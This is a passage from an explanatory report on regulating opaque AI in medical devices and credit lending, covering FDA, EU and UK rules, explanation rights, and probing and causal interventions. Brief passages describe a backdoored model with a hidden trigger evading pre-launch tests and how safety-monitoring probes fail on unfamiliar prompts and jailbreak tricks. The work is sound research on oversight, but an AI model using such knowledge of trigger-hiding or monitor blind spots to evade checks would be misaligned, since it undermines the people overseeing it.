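The 2026 update also matters for software like the hospital's drafting model. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements against some documentation tools that offer a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a healthcare provider is involved. The tool must not analyze the underlying image, and it must base its diagnostic recommendations on "well-understood and accepted sources". A model that summarized a radiologist's written findings and applied a published guideline might therefore qualify, but one that relied on a pattern learned from patient records probably would not, even if researchers could show exactly how it used the pattern.

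### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

A manufacturer can measure how often the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung, but it is much harder to test a language model that accepts almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time. No regulated generative AI device had reached the market when MedTech Dive examined the FDA's approach in 2026. On August 18 of that year, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess such devices. The paper is not guidance, even in draft form, and the agency states on the paper's web page that it does not communicate what evidence the FDA will expect in future submissions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions on which the FDA asked for comments.

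The FDA suggests assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that only provides information would rank low on independence, and one that acts by itself would rank high. Devices for patients may need stricter controls than devices for clinicians because patients are less likely to recognize an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

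The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to evaluating devices before launch. It accepts that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", which Digital Health Insights compares to being unable to test a medical student on every case she will ever see. The manufacturer would instead test the abilities that the device needs for its intended use.

The first step would be benchmarking. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would decide in advance what to test, how to score it, which experts would judge the answers and what would count as a pass. The second would be to confirm the results under clinical conditions, since a benchmark may not predict how well a device works in practice. The manufacturer might run the device on past patients' data, ask clinicians to judge how it handles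 real cases, or use shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. The FDA does not suggest that every device would need a prospective clinical study.

If the hospital's drafting model were a regulated device, its manufacturer might start by asking doctors to list the facts that a summary of each of 500 patient records must contain. It could then count how many of the model's summaries left out a drug allergy. In a shadow deployment, the model would summarize the records of current patients, and doctors would compare its summaries with ones their colleagues had written.

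The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for continuous monitoring afterward. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and checking for drift, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

The competency-based approach does not depend on interpreting the model. The FDA acknowledges the problem of opacity, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the phrase "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" from the discussion paper. But benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring all measure what a device does, so they offer a way to regulate a model that remains opaque.

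Under one proposal, the developer of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies build on) could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential master file, which device manufacturers could cite with permission. Innolitics reports that the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and the developer's commitments about updates. This information would not explain how the model produces a particular summary. But the developer is often the only party with access to the model's activations, so the master file would be a sensible place for mechanistic findings if the FDA ever wanted them.

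The comparison with medical students is imperfect because language models do not always generalize as predictably. A student who can treat pneumonia in an exam can almost certainly treat it in a patient with a different name. But a model with a hidden trigger, like the one planted in the insecure-code experiment, would pass any exam that did not contain the trigger, and monitoring might not detect the triggered behavior until it had affected patients.

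The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### International principles, the UK and the EU

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, agreed on ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice. The principles are short and general. For example, developers should focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team, and give users clear, essential information.

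The three regulators later added principles on transparency. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result or the basis for a decision, and explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic. Transparency includes communicating the logic "when available", along with the device's intended use, development and performance. The regulators therefore recognize that the logic of some devices will not be available, and a manufacturer can still be transparent about those devices by communicating the other information.

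The MHRA is also running AI Airlock, a program in which it works with manufacturers to find out how best to test AI devices. UK and US officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, applies to AI as it does to other medical software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually at least moderate in risk, so a notified body (an independent organization designated by a member state) must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems. The device regulation does not require manufacturers to explain a network's internal computations.

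European guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output is associated with the medical condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the result is useful for the intended patients. The first part somewhat resembles a bank's review of conceptual soundness, because it concerns whether the idea behind the software is medically reasonable. For the X-ray model, the manufacturer might cite research showing that radiologists can identify a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. That research would justify the idea behind the device, but the network could still be using the portable-machine shortcut.

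### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Hospitals sometimes develop models for their own patients. Under EU law, a hospital may make and use its own device without the usual certification if it does not transfer the device to another organization and no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. The hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, operate a quality management system, document the device, and review experience from its clinical use.

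The position in the United States is less clear. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He argues that these models should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated. A federal civil rights rule issued in 2024 already requires hospitals that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule concerns a tool's inputs rather than its internal computations, although a network can sometimes infer a patient's sex or race from other data.

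Whatever the legal position, a hospital that built the X-ray model would be sensible to run most of the checks in the FDA's draft guidance. It should test the model on images the developers never saw, compare its performance on images from portable and fixed machines, check whether radiologists use the ranking properly, and keep monitoring the results. A single hospital may not have enough patients to get reliable figures for small groups, and it may have no images from elsewhere. But it has complete access to the network, so its staff could use probes and interventions that would be impossible with most commercial products.

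## What explanation is owed to the people affected?

Supervisors' guidance is mostly voluntary, but several laws entitle individuals to an explanation, and they apply to lenders whatever kind of model they use. These laws cover individual decisions about people, and the most developed ones deal with credit. In the United States, for example, a bank must tell an applicant why it turned her down, but no federal law entitles a patient to a similar explanation of why an X-ray model put her image near the bottom of the queue.

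### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or tells the applicant she can ask for them.

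The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. So the bank could not just write that the transaction model gave the applicant a 14% chance of default. In its official interpretation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

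The notice does not have to give much detail about each reason. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had moved too recently, or why that matters. But under the official commentary, each reason must describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling.

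The commentary also describes how to derive reasons from a traditional credit score, which awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 185 and the applicant scored 138:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
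| Missed payments | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Debt relative to income | 38 | 44 | 6 |
| Savings | 50 | 47 | None |

The notice would list missed payments first and time in current job second. The lender could also compare her with all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

The transaction model does not award points, so the bank needs another way to divide up the score. Many lenders use SHAP or something similar, which requires a baseline to compare the applicant with, and the choice of baseline can change the reasons. Suppose the applicant had four overdrafts last year, while the average applicant had one and the average barely approved applicant had three. Overdrafts will look important if the baseline is the average applicant, and minor if it is the average barely approved applicant. Two banks using the same model could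 send her different reasons, and both could probably defend their method. The PRA's finding that SHAP can misrank inputs is a bigger problem here than in an internal report, because the notice must give the real reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars on AI lending

The CFPB once had explicit guidance on this problem. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), warned lenders against ticking the closest box on the sample form if it did not reflect the actual reason. It also suggested that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the lender had acted on where a customer shopped or what she bought, the kind of data the transaction model uses.

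The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires specific principal reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Consumer lawyers can also still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). A bank would therefore be sensible to write "frequent payments to gambling sites" if that is what counted against the applicant, even though no current circular asks for that much detail.

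### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

An accurate notice may not reveal discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as refusing someone a loan because of a characteristic like race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Regulation B recognized both until July 21, 2026, when a new rule removed disparate impact.

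The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute does not mention the effects of a lender's practices, and that earlier regulators relied only on its legislative history. The agency also worries that lenders might consider race or sex to avoid liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many warned that disparate impact is an important tool as lenders adopt AI. Their concern is reasonable, because a network trained on past loans can disadvantage women even if no one at the bank intends it to, and intent is then very hard to prove.

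The change also weakens the case for seeking a less discriminatory alternative. Under the usual disparate impact test, a lender can defend a policy by showing a legitimate business need, but it may still lose if another policy would meet that need equally well with less disparity. This matters for machine learning because developers can often train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate. Suppose one version of the transaction model approves 60% of men and 48% of women, while another predicts default just as well and approves 59% of men and 54% of women. Regulation B no longer gives the bank a reason to look for the second version, even though the bank would struggle to justify choosing the first.

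Disparate impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq has published a warning to lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis altogether. The bank would therefore need to be more careful using the transaction model for mortgages than for car loans, although state law might cover both. State rules are also in dispute. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that the state's rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

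The federal rule faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May 2026 with several other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the parties file their arguments, which are due by January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

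Mechanistic evidence adds little to a disparate impact claim, which depends mainly on comparing outcomes between groups. It could matter more to a claim of intentional discrimination. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of such discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Suppose the bank's analysts found that the transaction model infers customers' sex from their purchases and uses it to raise some scores. If the bank launched the model anyway, a plaintiff would surely present the finding as evidence of intent, which unfortunately gives a cautious bank a reason not to look for such problems.

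### The EU's right to meaningful information

European law requires more than a list of factors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain on the grounds that the lender made the final choice.

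The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what explanation the affected person should receive. A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. Yet the information it gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

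The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet must give CK a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the list proposed by an expert for the Austrian court, who thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The right exists mainly so that people can give their side and contest the decision, and most people could not use a formula to do that. The Court also ruled that a company must explain its model even if the model is complicated.

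For a credit profile, the Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could work this out for the transaction model by changing the inputs and rerunning it, without studying its activations. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The US notice doesn't have to explain how the data were used.

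Under the words "actually applied", a clear explanation that does not match what the model computed would not satisfy the ruling. CK has no way to check whether it matches, but a data protection authority or a court is better placed to do so. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general exemption for trade secrets. A court with its own expert could make some use of a circuit-level analysis, for example to test whether the company's simple explanation is faithful to the model, though the Court of Justice did not suggest that this would be necessary.

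The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit adds a right to human intervention when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. This right includes a clear explanation of the assessment. Member states were due to apply the directive from November 2026.

The GDPR right probably does not help the X-ray model's patients much, because a radiologist reads every image and makes the diagnosis. A patient who waited six hours because the model ranked her image last might argue that the ranking was itself an automated decision, but she would have to show that staff relied on it heavily and that the delay affected her significantly.

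### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that make and use high-risk systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties, and the new dates differ for the two industries:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The transaction model would fall into this group. A model that only detects financial fraud would not.
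- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law. This group includes most AI medical devices, such as the X-ray model.

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the organization using it can interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available, and disregard it if necessary. Both articles are aimed at users such as credit officers and radiologists, so neither gives an applicant or a patient anything directly.

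Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect the person, but it does not have to be fully automated. Article 86 could therefore help an applicant whose credit officer considered the score along with other evidence, a case that the GDPR right may not cover. It applies only to Annex III uses and only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so most patients could not rely on it. Annex III does mention emergency patient triage, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes ranking X-rays. Because Article 86 depends on the classification of high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use to applicants before December 2027.

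The requirement closest to mechanistic interpretability is in Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. The quoted phrase appears among the design specifications, next to design choices and what the system optimizes for, so a provider could probably comply by describing the architecture, the training objective and the main inputs. A circuit could add useful detail, but Annex IV does not require one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in calling mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for this requirement.

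Annex IV documentation is also for a different audience, and the refused applicant would never see it. The notified body would read the documentation for the X-ray model. A bank would normally assess its own credit model and keep the documentation with its other regulatory records, where its validators could use it.

### Turning a circuit into a reason

Suppose the bank refuses a personal loan because the transaction model predicts a 14% chance of default and the limit is 10%. The bank's analysts have studied the 12-layer network and concluded that "components in layers 8 to 10 drive the score". This would be useless in a notice to the applicant because it describes where the calculation happens and includes nothing about her account.

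The analysts first need to find out what those components respond to. They look at the customers for whom the components are most active and notice that many had a long gap between salary deposits. To check, they add a similar gap to other customers' records and see whether the components become active.

They also need to show that the salary gap mattered for this applicant, because the original finding was about customers in general. They could replace the applicant's activations in those layers with the activations of a similar customer who was paid on time. Suppose this lowers the prediction from 14% to 9%, while a similar test on the components that respond to card debt lowers it only to 13%. The salary gap then looks like the principal reason, provided that nothing else has a larger effect.

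Next, the analysts need a fact that the applicant can recognize. Her account shows no salary between March 3 and April 19. The analysts add a deposit in early April, adjust her balances to match, and rerun the whole model. If the prediction falls to 9% again, the bank has good evidence for its explanation. The circuit helped the analysts choose which change to try, but this last test needs only inputs and outputs, so the bank could have found the same reason without a circuit by trying many changes.

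In the United States, "gap in salary deposits" would probably be specific enough. The closest entry on the checklist in the CFPB's sample notice, "temporary or irregular employment", would be wrong if the applicant had kept her job throughout. In the EU, the bank should say more. It could tell her that the model used her account transactions, that the 47 days without a salary raised her estimated risk the most, and that it would have approved the loan if she had been paid in early April.

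She now has something to contest. Her employer may have changed payroll systems and paid two months together, in which case the model misread a harmless delay. Or she may have been on parental leave, and the bank would then have to ask whether the model treats other parents the same way and whether this affects women more than men.

The translation can go wrong if the components respond to large cash withdrawals as well as salary gaps, and the analysts notice only the gaps. The reason could also depend on how the analysts ran the tests. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring an effect in probabilities instead of the network's raw scores can change which components rank as most important. A different ranking could change the principal reason given in a notice. Lan and colleagues also note that an intervention can push activations into a state that ordinary inputs would not produce. Mahale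 found that equally defensible settings often led to different statements for the affected person, though in a small language model rather than a credit model.

The salary gap might also have mattered only because the applicant's balance was low. If either an on-time salary or a higher balance would have got her the loan, a notice that mentions only one would be misleading, so the bank should give both reasons.

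The hardest case is one where the analysts might prove that certain components raised the applicant's score without knowing what those components detect. The bank then cannot tell her why it refused her, and neither US nor EU law makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. The bank could keep changing the inputs until it finds a difference that she would recognize. If that failed, it would have to retrain the model on inputs that people can describe, or stop using it to refuse loans.

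## What can a probe establish?

A probe is usually the first thing to try when a bank's analysts know that a part of a network affects its scores but don't know what that part detects. Probes are quick to train and simple to explain, but they are also easy to overinterpret.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose validators want to probe layer 6 of the transaction model for irregular income. For each of 4,000 past customers, they save that layer's activations as a list of numbers, h, and use payroll records to label the customer 1 for irregular income or 0 for regular income. They train the probe on 3,000 customers and keep the other 1,000 for testing.

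The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any total z into a probability. Suppose the layer had only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b was −0.5. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the probe's estimated probability of irregular income would be about 65%. Training adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to the labels and leaves the transaction model unchanged.

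Suppose the probe classifies 88% of the 1,000 test customers correctly. If 70% of the test customers have regular income, always answering "regular" would score 70%, so the probe beats that baseline by 18 percentage points. Its score shows that a linear formula can predict the validators' labels for irregular income from layer 6, for customers like those in the sample. It doesn't show whether the same holds for small businesses or other layers.

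Even this may not reveal much about what the network learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that probes can extract significant information from networks with random weights. Validators should therefore train a second probe on a randomized copy of the transaction model, and perhaps a third on the raw account data. If these probes do just as well, layer 6 may only be passing along information that was already in the input.

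### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also learn a task itself, relying little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again on these labels. A probe can only succeed at this control task by memorizing which word got which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

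A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could memorize almost anything, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy barely fell. Barez and colleagues caution that low selectivity makes a probe's success hard to attribute to the network, but does not show that the property is absent.

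Validators could adapt this to a probe that detects whether a payment went to a gambling site. They would give each merchant a random label and see how well the probe learned those labels. It is less clear how to do this for a property of a whole customer, such as irregular income, because each customer appears only once. Belinkov notes the same difficulty for properties of whole sentences.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control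 probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bank whose irregular earners are mostly new customers could likewise shuffle labels among customers with accounts of the same age.

### Why the network may not use what a probe can read

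Validators could train and score the income probe without using the default probabilities the model outputs, so a good score cannot show that those probabilities depend on irregular income.

Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property therefore could not have helped with the task, but probes could still learn to read it from the models' activations.

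Concept erasure is a causal intervention that removes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses that property as well as encoding it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Because any deletion can do damage, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows three of the six properties they tested.

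| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT's word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily identify where phrases start, but erasing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. In a harder test, where BERT had to predict a hidden word, the same erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085), though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

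This kind of erasure is crude, since it can remove hundreds of dimensions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method of the same name, based on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a property exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of that property. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from BERT, while the older method removed 360. Erasure at layer 11 had the largest effect on BERT's predictions, although earlier research had found that linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. A validator who chose a layer by its probe score could easily miss the layer where the property most affects the model's predictions.

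Lan and colleagues recommend following any probe with a causal intervention. Erasure is one option, and activation patching is another.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. The validators might have used too few examples, poor labels or the wrong layer. The network might also encode the property in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a linear probe can miss. The researchers used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the activations of four image networks processing celebrity photographs. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks recovered the attributes with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. The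 researchers had deliberately removed the linear signal, but something similar might occur naturally. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe may fail to separate two groups even if the underlying concepts separate them cleanly. The problem appears when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

The right probe therefore depends on the claim. To show that a network makes a property easily available, validators should use a simple probe with high selectivity. To argue that a property is absent, they should try the most powerful probes they can train, at several layers, and accept that even these might miss it. They should also run the same procedure on something the network surely represents, such as the account balance. If the probes can't find that either, the procedure is faulty.

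### Race and sex in the transaction model

Suppose a fair-lending reviewer trains a probe that identifies customers' sex from the model's layer 6 activations with 85% accuracy, in a test sample that is half women. The reviewer can conclude that the network contains information about sex, even though the bank never included it in the inputs, and that later layers could use it. The reviewer would need more evidence to conclude that the scores depend on sex, let alone that the bank has discriminated.

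Race is harder to study because, outside mortgage lending, US banks generally may not ask applicants about it. Reviewers often estimate it from surnames and addresses instead, and a probe trained on those estimates might only be detecting where applicants live.

A probe can also succeed because the attribute is associated with the outcome. He et al. studied this with chest X-rays, where a tube in the chest often means that a doctor has already treated a collapsed lung. In their data, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. The diagnosis alone could therefore predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886. Classifiers using the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays reached 0.934. They still reached 0.870 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the activations did contain information about the tube itself. The reviewer at the bank should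 likewise test the probe among customers with the same predicted risk. If it fails there, it was probably detecting risk, which differs between men and women.

The reviewer could then erase sex from layer 6 and see whether the scores change. But erasure also removes legitimate information that correlates with sex, such as income. When He and colleagues erased information about the tube, a linear classifier's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. When they erased only the tube-related differences within each diagnosis, it fell only to 0.865. Most of the first drop came from deleting information that the tube and the disease shared. A reviewer who saw a similar drop in the transaction model's accuracy might wrongly attribute it to the model's use of sex.

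Erasure is not a reliable remedy either. In the paper that introduced the erasure method LEACE, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. Erasing gender from the activations reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, and overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158. A bank that retrained the last layers of its model after erasure could have the same problem.

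The probe is more useful for working out where a disparity comes from once the reviewer has found one by comparing approval rates.

### Probes as run-time monitors

A probe can also run alongside a model and raise an alert when it detects something wrong. For this purpose, the probe only needs to accurately predict the property it monitors, whether or not the network uses that property.

Google uses probes in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models. A probe costs very little to run because the model has already computed the activations. The best probes performed about as well as a language model that read every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also sent a language model the 8%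 of prompts that the probe classified with the least confidence. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

Suppose the hospital wants a probe to flag clinical summaries that contain a serious error. (If it rents the model that drafts the summaries, the vendor would have to run the probe.) Of 10,000 summaries, 1% contain such an error. The probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the summaries without one.

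| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because there are 99 sound summaries for every bad one. A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 95% accurate, but a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

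The probe might still be worth having. Doctors who checked only the flagged summaries would read 585 instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 errors. But after dozens of false alarms, they might start to dismiss alerts without reading them. For half the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

A second check could reduce false alarms. If a language model compared each flagged summary with the patient's record, and confirmed 90% of the real errors but only 10% of the false alarms, doctors would see about 130 alerts, of which 81 would be correct. However, the system would miss 19 errors instead of 10. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well misjudge the same summaries.

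### Probes on unfamiliar data

These error rates hold only while new cases resemble the ones in the test. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious prompts was 98.8% accurate on data like its training set, but it detected only 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The researchers suspected that such probes learn superficial patterns, so they compared them with simple classifiers that only count short sequences of words. A validator can easily run the same comparison. If a word-counting classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be responding to wording rather than meaning.

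Other probes have held up much better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets with unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They had removed formatting differences from the training data, such as closing brackets, that revealed which dataset a prompt came from, and had included harmless prompts that looked harmful. This preparation may explain much of the difference, though the two teams also used different models and tests.

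Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design. Their hardest problem was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over a whole document, a few harmful lines barely affect the result. Designs that use the highest-scoring part of the document worked better. A hospital that trained its monitor on one-page summaries should test it again before using it on fifty-page records.

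### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make probes more robust, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features, instead of every activation, might be less likely to learn accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, including with scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. Probes built on sparse autoencoders beat ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. A version that combined information from the whole text beat them 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% once the ordinary methods could do the same.

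One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on a French translation of the text. An analyst could sensibly have labeled it "mentions of living rooms," but that label would have been too broad.

Smith and colleagues similarly found that probes using about 20 sparse autoencoder features worked on familiar data but did distinctly worse than ordinary linear probes on new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Because of this and other work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In an artificial test with known features, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

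Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments do not test whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because even a perfect set of features might not produce a better classifier. He also argued that a probe is not really an interpretability technique if people only use it to classify. His second point seems right, and it means a bank should file evidence from a probe that only raises alerts under ongoing monitoring. The probe's good performance would add little to a case for conceptual soundness.

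An ordinary linear probe is a sensible default for a property that validators can name and label. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, since a probe can only find a property that someone has chosen in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a sparse autoencoder feature for punctuation could separate human from AI writing in one dataset, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw in the dataset with an ordinary probe, by looking at the text that activated it most.

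## What can a causal intervention establish?

To find out whether the transaction model uses the information that a probe can read, the validator has to change the activations and see how the default probability responds. Most of the difficulties below arise because this experiment tests an altered network, while the bank will use the unaltered one.

### Four ways to intervene

Suppose the maker of the X-ray model suspects that the model uses the portable-machine shortcut, and the maker's analysts have found a group of components in layer 5 that respond to image texture.

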